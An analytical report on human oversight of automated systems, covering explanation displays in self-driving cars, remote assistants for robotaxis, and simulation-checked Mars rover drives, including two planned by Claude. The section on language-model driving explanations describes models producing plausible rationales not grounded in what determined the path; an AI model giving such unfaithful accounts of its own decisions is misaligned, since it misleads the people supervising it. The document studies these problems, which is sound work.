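In *How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?* (2021), Colley, Krauss and colleagues at Ulm University in Germany studied displays for people who aren't expected to supervise the car at all. They used virtual reality to put 20 people in critical situations, such as a pedestrian crossing unexpectedly. They compared four visual designs, based on augmented reality, a head-up display or strips of light, with a ride with no visualisation.

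All four designs raised trust, perceived safety, perceived intelligence and acceptance. The differences between the designs were rarely significant, but with only 20 participants, the experiment could have missed real ones. Alternatively, passengers may have mostly wanted a sign that the car had noticed the pedestrian, and almost any sign may have been enough.

In a larger Ulm study, *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations* (Colley, Rädler and colleagues, 2022), 216 people watched a recorded drive online through a simulated augmented-reality windscreen. The graphics showed what the car had detected, what it predicted other road users would do and what it planned to do, either separately or in combination. The researchers measured trust, mental load, situation awareness and perceived safety.

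Participants rated the prediction graphics worse than those for detection and planning. When they disliked a visualisation, they also thought less of the car's abilities, although the footage came from a recorded drive that the graphics couldn't affect. A passenger's opinion of the driving therefore depends partly on the quality of the graphics, which makes it harder for a display to convey how good the driving is. The researchers also saw signs of overtrust in general.

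Neither Ulm study measured whether people could detect a planning error. That is reasonable for passengers, who usually can't correct one, but it means a carmaker can't cite these results as evidence that a display helps supervisors.

### Explanations that language models write

In most of these experiments, researchers provided the messages, and they knew what the simulated car was doing and why. A commercial system has to produce its own messages. For a simple planner, engineers can attach a fixed phrase to each rule, such as "Slow vehicle ahead" for an overtaking rule. Driving models that learn from examples have no such rules, so developers train them to write explanations as well.

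The training text often comes from observers. For *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues had people watch dashcam videos and write down what the driver was doing and why. The annotators couldn't know the driver's actual reasons, so they gave plausible ones, and a model trained on their descriptions learns to do the same. The researchers distinguished explanations grounded in what the driving software attends to from after-the-fact rationalisations.

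For its driving model Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA used automatic labelling and human review to link driving decisions to causes visible before the decision, which prevents an explanation from relying on later events. It then used reinforcement learning to make the model's written reasoning match its planned path. Software converts the path into simple actions, such as slowing or steering left, and rewards the model when these agree with the actions in its reasoning. This training improved consistency by 37% on NVIDIA's own measure.

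A check of this kind can establish that a caption describes the manoeuvre correctly, but not that it gives the real reason for it. If the caption reads "nudging left for the van" and the path bends left, the model earns the same reward even if the path bends left because the model has learned to copy the car in front.

To test whether a stated reason determined the path, researchers have to change something and see the effect. If the caption says the car is steering around a van, they can remove the van from the camera image. If the van was the reason, the path should straighten and the caption should stop mentioning it. A test of this kind exposed the mismatch in Alpamayo 1.5. Researchers can also edit the reasoning and see whether the path changes, as in *VLADriveBench*, but that doesn't test whether the model's own words describe what determined the path.

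A cruder test is to remove the camera image. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested 12 models that combine vision and language on more than 20,000 driving questions, with clear images, degraded images or no image. When the image was degraded or missing, the models often gave plausible answers based on general knowledge or cues in the question. A model could therefore produce the explanation "slowing for pedestrians near the crossing" only because it has learned that pedestrians are common near crossings, while a driver reading it would naturally assume that the car had detected some.

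Even a faithful explanation can arrive too late. A ten-word sentence takes about four seconds to say at an ordinary speaking rate, and a car at 50 km/h travels 56 metres in that time. The planner will have revised the path many times by then. Designers can wait until a plan is stable before announcing it, but that leaves the driver less time to object.

### Does an explanation make trust more accurate?

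Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system as much as its performance warrants. On an optimistic view, announcements help by letting people regularly compare what the car announces with what they see on the road. A driver who hears "Changing lane for slow lorry" can look for the lorry, and learns that the car handles such situations if it is there, or to be careful if it is not.

In *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), a simulated driving study with 232 people, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues introduced errors into the car's explanations while keeping the driving the same. The errors made participants less comfortable relying on the car, less confident in its ability and less satisfied with the explanations. More serious errors had larger effects. People do pay attention to the content of a message, at least when the mistake is noticeable.

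If a caption is wrong because the car has misperceived the road, lower trust is appropriate. If the path is sound but the language component has generated a bad caption for it, people may lose trust in a car that is driving well, and may even take over and make the situation worse. It is more dangerous when the path is the part that is wrong, as a caption can describe the scene fluently and accurately while the planned path ignores it.

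The case against announcements is that people may trust a system more simply because it offers reasons. Eiband and colleagues (2019) tested this with a food recommendation system in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty participants received real explanations, explanations with no useful information, or none. The empty explanations led to about as much trust as the real ones. The sample was small and choosing a meal is much less serious than changing lanes, but two other findings fit the same pattern. The Ulm researchers found that very different displays raised trust by similar amounts, and Wang and colleagues found that adding a path line raised trust in a car that kept failing to deal with hazards.

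These findings are compatible because people lower their trust when they notice a message is wrong and raise it when the message seems fine. During a silent failure, the message usually still seems fine, so announcements are likely to raise trust when a supervisor most needs to doubt the car.

Specific messages are probably better than vague ones in this respect, but people may not enjoy them. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, gave 39 people specific or abstract explanations in a driving simulator while varying how often the car's perception was wrong. Specific explanations made passengers feel safer when there were few errors, and more anxious when they revealed many. The anxiety was justified, but a carmaker that chooses messages by asking customers how relaxed they feel could easily treat that anxiety as a defect and remove the details that revealed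 the errors.

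## Remote assistants who approve or suggest paths for driverless cars

A driverless taxi has no driver to reject a lane change. If the software can't determine whether to pull out round a parked van, it can request help from a remote assistant, who may be in another state or on another continent. The assistant usually has more time than a supervising driver, because the car has often stopped, but sees only what the car sends.

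Much of the public detail about this work comes from an inquiry by US senator Edward Markey. In February 2026 he sent 14 questions to Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, and to May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Interiano (2026) replied for Aurora in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, and the other six companies also sent letters. Markey's office analysed the replies in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

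### One request, from the stop to the answer

Suppose a Waymo taxi stops behind a van because the software can't tell whether the van is parked or about to move. Waymo said in its letter that its cars request help in ambiguous situations where more context might be useful, even when the software could confidently proceed alone. A matching system sends the request to an available agent certified for that type of question. The agent looks at the scene, enters an answer and returns to a common pool. Waymo's agents don't follow particular cars, so this one is probably seeing the street for the first time.

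Meanwhile, the car keeps making its own decisions. If the van drives away, the car no longer needs an answer. Waymo told Markey that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests before an agent replies. If an answer arrives, the software checks it against the current sensor data and can use or reject it.

The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for Waymo's US centres and 250 for those abroad, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The images must reach the agent and the answer must return to the car, so transmission takes roughly 0.3 seconds for US centres and 0.5 for those abroad. Waymo said only that the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the agent presumably spends most of that time looking at the images and answering. If an exchange took five seconds, a cyclist riding at 18 km/h would travel 25 metres during it.

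The car therefore has to check the answer against conditions on the street when it moves. Waymo gave Markey an example in which a car waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make space, the assistant proposed rejoining the road, and the car did so.

### What the assistant is asked to do

In the simplest exchange, the agent answers a factual question. A Waymo agent may have to say whether anyone is still in the car, whether the cabin is clean, or whether a vehicle ahead is a school bus with its lights flashing. The planner then uses the answer to choose what the car does. This exchange doesn't need a plan preview, so an agent could answer without learning what the car will do as a result.

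Motional and May Mobility describe remote assistants who approve or suggest plans. When a Motional car meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up area, it stops and sends the assistant a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The assistant can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two successive lane changes to get past a blockage. May Mobility's assistants can approve or suggest choices that would take the vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. This is management by consent, as with the airline pilots, but the assistant is under less time pressure because the car is stationary. The assistant can judge the manoeuvre itself, although accepting it may be the quickest way to finish the request.

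Assistants at Waymo and Zoox can also suggest a path, which the software then reviews. Zoox's tool shows assistants the vehicle's visual and audio input and its planned actions before they make a suggestion. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. An agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

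Tesla's operators can give advice, change the car's path or nudge it a short distance. As a last resort, they can also drive it briefly. They can take control only when the car is travelling at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits them to 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla says this lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for somebody to reach it.

Delay matters much more for this kind of control. If the signal took 250 milliseconds each way, a car at 10 mph would travel more than two metres between the camera recording a hazard and the operator's command reaching the brakes, even if the operator reacted instantly.

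The limits and delays below come from the companies' letters and their later correspondence with Markey's staff.

| Company | What assistants can do | Remote control of movement | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | None | Not given |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | None | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms |
| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest another | None | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back |
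| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | None | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car | Up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths | 2 mph tool for leaving a fast road, used only in training as of February 2026 | Median 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest paths | None | Worst case 333 ms |

### Seventy people and four million miles a week

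As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. About half of its agents worked in the United States and half in the Philippines. The fleet has since grown. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026) reported in November that a federal inquiry into almost 2,900 vehicles covered nearly three quarters of Waymo's fleet, which implies a total of around 3,900. If 70 agents were still on duty, each would cover about 56 cars. Waymo told Markey that requests grow more slowly than mileage and that it adjusts staffing to match.

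All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Waymo called the number of requests immaterial because its cars resolve so many of them alone. That objection is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to the proportion of answers that changed a car's plan, which Markey also asked for and Waymo withheld as confidential.

The staffing figures set an upper limit on agents' time per ride. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo provided about 400,000 rides a week. That is less than two minutes per ride, including time spent waiting for requests or dealing with collisions. Agents therefore can't be driving the cars for most of each trip, but they could be giving several 15-second answers on every ride. These figures are compatible with both the company's description of a "limited, supporting role" and the senator's suspicion that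 it relies heavily on people.

Motional reported that help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% in 2026, but it did not disclose how often remote interactions occur. The company credits better lane changing and obstacle avoidance, though the share could also have fallen because other kinds of request increased.

The letters contain no error rates for assistants. Waymo judges its agents on correctness and handling time, and it immediately suspends an agent's certificate after a mistake until the agent retrains. Motional measures how often agents complete an interaction successfully and how long they take. Speed and accuracy can conflict when an agent needs more time to check an ambiguous picture. Markey also asked about crashes and near misses that remote assistance had contributed to. Motional said there had been none, while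 Waymo and May Mobility treated the information as confidential.

### The school bus in Austin

The clearest public example of a remote assistant giving a wrong answer comes from Austin, Texas, where the law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary facts.

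At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus was picking up children on an undivided road with two through-lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car passed the bus, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it followed, but nobody crashed.

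*NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), a Reuters report in The Star, attributes the car's request for help to the passing traffic. The safety board gives only the order of events. The car was already doing the right thing when it requested help. If Reuters is right, human drivers who broke the law made the software less certain of a correct decision.

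Waymo had told Markey that its software is designed to reject unsafe path suggestions. But the agent in Michigan didn't suggest a path. The agent answered that there was no school bus with active signals, and the software then made its own plan based on that answer. The answer removed a reason for the car to wait, and a check for obstacles would have found a clear lane. Each later check could have worked correctly and still allowed the car to go.

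A car's ability to reject a remote assistant's answer is useful when the car can detect the danger without relying on that answer. In Waymo's cyclist example, the car's sensors detected someone about to enter the suggested route. In Austin, the danger depended on the same thing the car had asked about, so the software had no equally clear evidence against the answer.

A simple probability calculation illustrates the problem, although Waymo hasn't said how its software weighs an answer. Let p be the car's estimate, before it asks, that the signals are active, and r the share of such questions that assistants answer correctly, whichever answer is right. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

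p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r]

If p is 60% and r is 99%, the result is about 1.5%. If assistants are right only 90% of the time, it is about 14%, which is far too high a risk when children are boarding a bus and the alternative is a short wait. If the software's initial estimate that the signals are on is 99%, the probability is still 50% after a "No" from an assistant with 99% accuracy, so the car should stay where it is. But the software would have less need for help in that case. It is most likely to need help when its own evidence is too weak to show that an answer is wrong, and outsiders don't know the value of r.

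The prompt may have made matters worse because it combined two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. With separate questions, the car could have learned that it was facing a school bus and been more cautious about whether the signals were on. Showing the agent a proposed plan to pass the bus would also have made the consequence of the answer obvious. The safety board hasn't said what the agent saw or why the answer was wrong.

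Markey's staff argued that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. That criticism is fair, but two explanations they raised don't fit the facts well. They asked whether the agent had a US driving licence, but the Waymo agents who need only a foreign licence work in the Philippines, and this one was in Michigan. They also asked whether a slow connection had given the agent outdated information, but the stop arms were still out when the car drove past, so even a picture a few seconds old should have shown them.

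### After the software fix

Waymo had already recalled its software over a different fault involving school buses. In its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company explained that cars had stopped or slowed for a bus and then set off again because the software determined that they were blocking the bus. The fault appeared with an August 2025 release that changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. The corrected software no longer prioritises moving out of the way over staying put for a school bus with flashing lights. All 3,067 affected vehicles had it by 17 November, eight weeks before the January incident. However, the correction can't help if a remote assistant has wrongly told the software that the lights are off and it has accepted that answer.

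Federal regulators have since questioned whether the fix was adequate, and on 6 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations the agency identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the agency kept the total confidential. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how many of the violations involved a wrong answer from a person. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no school bus citations since March.

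According to Audacy, the safety board's inquiry also continues, and the board is looking into a 25 March incident in which a Waymo passed another Austin bus. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

Waymo's broader defence is its crash record. Over its first 127 million driverless miles, the company reported 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers had in the same areas. That figure includes any crashes caused by assistants' mistakes, so it is good evidence that those mistakes haven't caused many serious crashes. It doesn't include traffic violations that don't lead to a crash, such as illegally passing a bus.

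Human drivers pass buses too, and they drove five of the six vehicles in Austin. But Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, cites rough calculations that put Waymo's rate of school bus violations at perhaps ten times that of human drivers. He also criticised the company for refusing the Austin school district's request to stop operating during school bus hours. A low rate of serious crashes doesn't answer that criticism, because Waymo could have reduced this risk while it worked on a fix.

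### When many cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Early on, the cars mostly proceeded without trouble. By evening the requests were overloading the system, and some cars sat at junctions waiting for a response, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

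A backlog can develop very quickly once requests exceed the assistants' capacity. Suppose 70 assistants each take 15 seconds per request, so that together they can answer 280 a minute. At 250 requests a minute, most cars get an answer promptly. At 300, the queue grows by 20 a minute, and after half an hour a new request has to wait about two minutes. At 400 requests a minute, the wait after half an hour is nearly 13 minutes. (Waymo's actual numbers for that night aren't public.)

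Companies can plan for ordinary variation in demand for remote assistance because cars usually run into trouble at different times. Waymo forecasts demand by city, time of day and expected mileage. During a power cut, however, a large part of the fleet faces the same ambiguity at once. The waiting cars then obstruct traffic and may create new problems for others. A commentary from Stanford CIS pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing a street could therefore mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if assistants deal with each car separately.

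The delays also affected emergency services. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and in at least one case emergency personnel waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked Waymo to take its cars off the road after hearing that they were blocking emergency vehicles. Waymo later told state regulators that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", but Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company didn't say how many cars had stalled.

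Waymo apologised for the disruption at a city hearing in March 2026, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood challenged its reliance on operators in the Philippines during an emergency. Waymo's Chinmay Jain replied that their location "had no implications" for the outage, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Jain was probably right about distance, since an extra tenth of a second each way hardly matters to a car that is waiting minutes for a reply. The number of operators available matters far more. Jain said Waymo could add operators to meet demand, but it evidently didn't add enough on the night of the power cut.

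Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, argued that it showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

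Other companies describe different safeguards against overload. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and will bring in more assistants or reduce the number of available taxis. Aurora requires that a lorry remain safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the motorway. Stopping may well be the safest response for a single vehicle, but in San Francisco many stopped cars became a hazard to people who needed an ambulance or a fire engine.

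Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small. Fewer checks should mean shorter queues, but also fewer chances for a person to stop a bad crossing. Little is lost if agents were almost always right to confirm the car's plan, but the loss could be serious if they had regularly stopped mistakes. The public can't tell which without knowing how often an agent's answer changed the plan.

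### How well assistants judge a scene

Research on remote driving offers limited guidance on remote assistance, because an assistant who answers a question about a stationary car doesn't need continuous feedback to steer. Markey's staff cited a 2019 paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues for the finding that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but added that no research had identified the delay at which remote assistance becomes dangerous. The finding therefore supports strict limits on Tesla's direct control more than it supports concern about Waymo's 250-millisecond connection to the Philippines.

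The Australian experiment with photographs of planned paths is in some ways closer to remote assistants' work, because participants judged a still scene and had no steering wheel. Professional assistants have far more training than the participants but presumably see bad plans much less often. The participants' 87% accuracy also does not show how well people answer factual questions, such as whether a bus has its lights on.

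Agents who join a scene halfway through have particular difficulty with situation awareness. A driver waiting opposite the Austin bus would have seen it pull up, put out its stop arms and open its door. An agent from a common pool has to work out the situation from what the car sends, while other cars may be waiting for an answer. Zoox says its assistants monitor the fleet even before a car requests help. This might give them more context, but it also divides their attention among several vehicles.

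Working hours and breaks vary by company. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour day or night shifts, with breaks. Tesla's typically do 7.5 hours of active work per shift. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, and Waymo lets agents log out when they are tired. The companies describe training, supervision and drug testing in some detail, but the letters contain no data on whether accuracy falls as a shift goes on or as requests build up.

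Waymo also cites a 2025 independent audit, in which the certification company TÜV SÜD visited one of its centres, reviewed training and daily operations, and confirmed that the programme followed an industry guide to remote assistance. The audit is useful evidence that Waymo follows its own procedures and that its agents don't drive the cars, but it doesn't measure how often agents give wrong answers. Waymo already trains agents on recordings of real events, so it could measure this by replaying scenes whose correct answers it knows. It could then publish a hit rate and a false alarm rate for each type of request.

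### Legal duties in Germany and the United States

Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires a driverless vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a person who can remotely deactivate it and approve manoeuvres it proposes. Approval is typically needed when the vehicle can continue its journey only by breaking a traffic rule, such as by crossing a solid line to pass a parked van. The vehicle must first put itself in a safe state, usually by stopping. It then proposes one or more manoeuvres and sends the supervisor enough data to judge them.

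The supervisor may release a manoeuvre only if the data allow a proper assessment and the manoeuvre wouldn't endanger traffic. Even then, the vehicle must not carry it out if it would put people at risk. This arrangement resembles Motional's plan approval more than Waymo's questions of fact, and has the advantage of having the supervisor judge an action. But it depends on the vehicle detecting that the action would break a rule. If the software wrongly classifies a school bus's signals as off, it will treat passing the bus as legal and won't request a release.

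The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance, according to the office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Zoox, however, operates under a federal exemption that expressly permits remote guidance and requires training and reporting.

California regulates the workforce more directly. In March 2026, Zoox told Markey that it trained its assistants to meet the requirements of section 227.38(f) of the state's motor vehicle rules. Nuro said the state reviews its California-based assistants and adds them to its permits. Such rules can keep unqualified people out of the job, but they don't set a minimum accuracy for the assistants' answers.

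A separate California law, Assembly Bill 1777, addresses problems like those first responders had in San Francisco. Since July 2026, companies have had to maintain a dedicated emergency phone line and give officials near a vehicle a way to speak to a remote operator. When an emergency official tells a company to keep its cars out of an area, the company has two minutes to direct them to leave or avoid it. Police can also issue the company a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but a notice that a car passed a school bus doesn't show whether the software or a remote assistant misjudged the signals.

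## Simulating Mars rover drives before the commands are sent

*Tradeoffs Between Directed and Autonomous Driving on the Mars Exploration Rovers* (Biesiadecki, Leger and Maimone, 2007) explains how staff at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) drove Spirit and Opportunity, twin rovers that landed in January 2004. A signal to Mars and back takes between 8 and 42 minutes, according to the paper, while a remote assistant's answer reaches a stopped taxi in a fraction of a second.

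Soviet operators could steer the Lunokhod rovers on the Moon by watching pictures and sending commands, because a signal takes less than three seconds to travel to the Moon and back. On Mars, the twin rovers' solar panels usually allowed at most four hours of driving a day. An operator who moved a rover one metre at a time and waited 20 minutes for each new picture would cover 12 metres in that time. JPL instead sent each rover a full day's commands in the morning and received the results at the end of the day.

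Reviewers can spend hours on the plan, but once the rover starts driving, nobody on Earth can stop it in time. The plan must therefore also specify when the rover should stop itself.

### One planning day

Spirit's drive on sol 436 shows the process well. (A sol is a Martian day, about 40 minutes longer than a day on Earth.) The rover was on steep, rocky ground, and its drivers worked from pictures it had taken on sol 434.

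After a drive, the team typically requested eight to twelve pairs of stereo images in the direction of travel. Software compared the two images in each pair to measure distances, then built a three-dimensional mesh of the terrain, which it could colour by slope or height. Drivers could measure a rock by clicking on two points. The best cameras could measure distances usefully out to about 70 metres, but a slight rise 50 metres away could hide several metres of ground behind it.

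The drivers then marked obstacles, placed waypoints and drew keep-out zones, areas that would make the rover halt before it reached a hazard. They also chose a driving mode for each stretch. In a directed drive, often called a blind drive, the rover follows the commanded path and estimates its position by counting wheel turns. AutoNav, the onboard navigation software, takes pictures of the ground ahead and steers around obstacles. Visual odometry compares pictures taken before and after each short step to measure how far the rover has really moved. The safer modes were much slower on the twin rovers' 20 MHz computers, and a rover usually had only one and a half to two hours to drive.

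| Driving mode | Top speed | Checks the ground ahead | Measures true movement | Time for 45 metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed (blind) | 124 m/h | No | No | 22 minutes |
| AutoNav | 36 m/h | Yes | No | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| Visual odometry | 10 m/h | No | Yes | 4 hours 30 minutes |
| Both together | 6 m/h | Yes | Yes | 7 hours 30 minutes |

The drivers then prepared the commands in the Rover Sequencing and Visualization Program (RSVP), which Maxwell, Cooper and colleagues describe in *The Best of Both Worlds*. One part, RoSE, lists every command and its settings in a table. The other, HyperDrive, shows an animated rover carrying out the commands on the terrain mesh. A change in one appears immediately in the other. Each rover typically needed more than 100 commands a day, and sometimes 500.

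The team reviewed the animation first and the command details later. In the first months, preparing a drive of 20 to 40 metres often took up to ten hours. With practice, drivers often needed two to four hours to prepare a drive of more than 100 metres.

On sol 436, Spirit drove 2 metres in directed and guarded modes, 19 metres with visual odometry and 10.5 metres with AutoNav before reaching its planned time limit. The drivers plotted its actual course on the old images and on new ones from sol 438. The AutoNav stretch, about a third of the drive, had taken the rover behind a ridge, onto ground that appeared only in the new images. So the reviewers had approved a direction and a set of limits for that stretch without seeing the ground.

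### What the simulation computes

HyperDrive simulates each command it can, then updates the model rover's position, heading and joint angles. When the wheels rest on the terrain mesh, the suspension angles determine the body's tilt and ground clearance. Spirit and Opportunity had 29 centimetres of clearance on flat ground, so drivers avoided obstacles of 20 centimetres or more. The rovers were stable up to a tilt of 45 degrees, but slopes above 25 degrees needed special planning.

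The simulation also has to predict what the rover's own software will do. RSVP contained a copy of the flight software that checks terrain for hazards, and coloured the mesh green, yellow or red to show the result. JPL's *RSVP for MSL* describes how engineers connected the tools to a fuller simulation of the flight software for Curiosity, which landed in 2012. According to Tech Briefs, that version also tracks resources such as time, power and temperature, so a driver can check whether a sequence will run too long.

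A copy of the flight software has the same limitations as the original. The twin rovers' software could detect only geometric hazards, such as rocks, steps and steep slopes. It could not distinguish soft sand from firm ground ahead of the rover, so it could mark a smooth patch of deep sand green, as safe.

Soil is the hardest part of a drive to simulate. When wheels lose their grip, the rover travels less far than their turning would suggest. Engineers measure this as

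slip = 1 − (distance moved / distance the wheels turned)

In February 2004, Opportunity's wheels turned far enough to cover 320 centimetres on a sandy crater slope, but the rover moved only 160 centimetres, according to SpaceNews. That is 50% slip; at 100%, the wheels turn but the rover does not move.

Expert drivers couldn't reliably predict slip from pictures either. On sol 399, Spirit reached 100% slip on a 16-degree slope, but a few metres further on it slipped only 20% on a steeper, 19-degree slope. Biesiadecki and colleagues found no discernible difference in the surface.

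A better simulation needs a model of how soil gives way under a wheel. Arvidson, van Dyke and colleagues, in *Mars Exploration Rover Opportunity Terramechanics Across Ripple-covered Bedrock in Meridiani Planum*, describe one called Artemis, which they built after Opportunity had been on Mars for years. It uses the classical Bekker–Wong relationships. The best known gives the pressure p that soil can support when a wheel has sunk to depth z:

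p = (k₁/b + k₂) · zⁿ

Here b is the width of the contact patch, and k₁, k₂ and n are constants that depend on the soil. On Earth, engineers can measure these constants by pressing a plate into the ground. For Mars, the researchers adjusted the model's soil properties until it reproduced past drives, including a ripple crossing with up to 58% slip. They intended to use Artemis to plan risky drives on soil-covered slopes. It could help drivers anticipate problems on soil similar to what the rover had already crossed, but they would still have to guess whether the next patch was similar.

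### Mistakes found at the desk

RSVP was good at exposing mistakes in the commands. Maxwell and colleagues describe a case in which a driver entered five joint angles for Spirit's or Opportunity's robotic arm. Each angle was acceptable on its own, but HyperDrive reported a collision in the following command. The picture showed that when the cluster of tools at the end of the arm rotated, one of them would hit the rover's forearm. The driver replaced the movement with a longer series of movements that kept the tools clear.

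In another case, the animated arm suddenly began moving very slowly. The driver looked at the command in RoSE and found a speed setting of 0.1 where it should have been 1.0. An automatic check for illegal values would have accepted 0.1 because it is a valid setting, so catching the error required someone who knew how fast the arm was supposed to move.

Maxwell and colleagues, who helped build the tool, acknowledge that these examples are anecdotes and that nobody had tried to measure its benefit. No one inserted faulty commands to see how many the rover reviewers would find, so their detection rate is unknown. The examples are still convincing evidence that the tool helps catch errors of this kind, because the simulation made the fault obvious and the cause was easy to confirm.

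Other faults got through because the drivers had misunderstood how parts of the software would interact. On one drive, the sequence could detect that a time-of-day limit had stopped the rover, clear the resulting error and let the rover finish its end-of-day tasks. But the drivers had forgotten to allow for a slip check running after that stop. The check detected no movement and blocked further driving.

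The rover driver's log *Opportunity Sol 789 (Spirit Sol 809)* (2011) describes a similar surprise. The team had told Opportunity to stop if slip exceeded 70%. The rover stopped on a ripple even though none of its reported slip figures exceeded 70%, because the flight software had applied a threshold of about 52%. Both mistakes wasted driving time but did not endanger the rover, because in each case the software stopped it too readily.

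### Two drives planned by an AI model

Perseverance, which landed in 2021, makes many more of its own steering decisions than Spirit and Opportunity did. It has used AutoNav to evaluate the terrain for more than 90% of its distance, compared with about 5% for the two earlier rovers, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026). AutoNav steers between waypoints chosen by planners on Earth, usually no more than 100 metres apart. Reviewers therefore approve the waypoints and limits for a drive, but the rover chooses much of the exact path as it drives.

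On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along waypoints generated by Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) calls these the first AI-planned drives on another world. Claude identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples from orbital images and terrain-slope data, and produced a continuous route.

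Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that JPL's engineers gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised and revised its own waypoints, and wrote the commands in the rover's specialised language.

The engineers then ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. JPL says this was to make sure the commands were compatible with the flight software. Anthropic adds that the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route.

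The engineers made only minor changes to Claude's plan. Anthropic describes one, which came from the rover's ground-level photographs. Claude had planned without these pictures, which showed more clearly where sand ripples bordered a tight passage, so the drivers divided the route more precisely there. Neither account mentions a correction that resulted from the simulation.

JPL's statement that Claude used "the same imagery and data" as human planners seems to conflict with Anthropic's version, since rover drivers normally use ground-level pictures too. Anthropic's version is more specific and fits JPL's own description of the inputs, which mentions only orbital images and slope data. Each pixel in those images covers roughly 30 centimetres of ground, so a rock large enough to threaten a rover can be hard to see.

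The simulation may have found no problems because the commands were sound, and that result was still useful before a drive that nobody could interrupt. But if the simulation's map omits a ripple, all half a million variables can still have reasonable values. Here, the reviewers improved the route because they had a second view of the ground.

NASA's map of the second drive marks seven waypoints and shows that the actual track closely followed the planned one. This is good evidence that the plan was workable, but weaker evidence about how well Claude judged the terrain, because AutoNav could steer around smaller obstacles between the waypoints. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* explains how the lab used a tool called Caspian after the drive to replay the paths AutoNav had considered and show why it chose the one it did. These replays can help drivers predict AutoNav's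 behaviour on later drives, but they can't be used to check a plan before the rover carries it out.

The engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve the time needed to plan a route. Two successful drives can't show how often such routes would contain a serious mistake, or how many of those mistakes reviewers would find.

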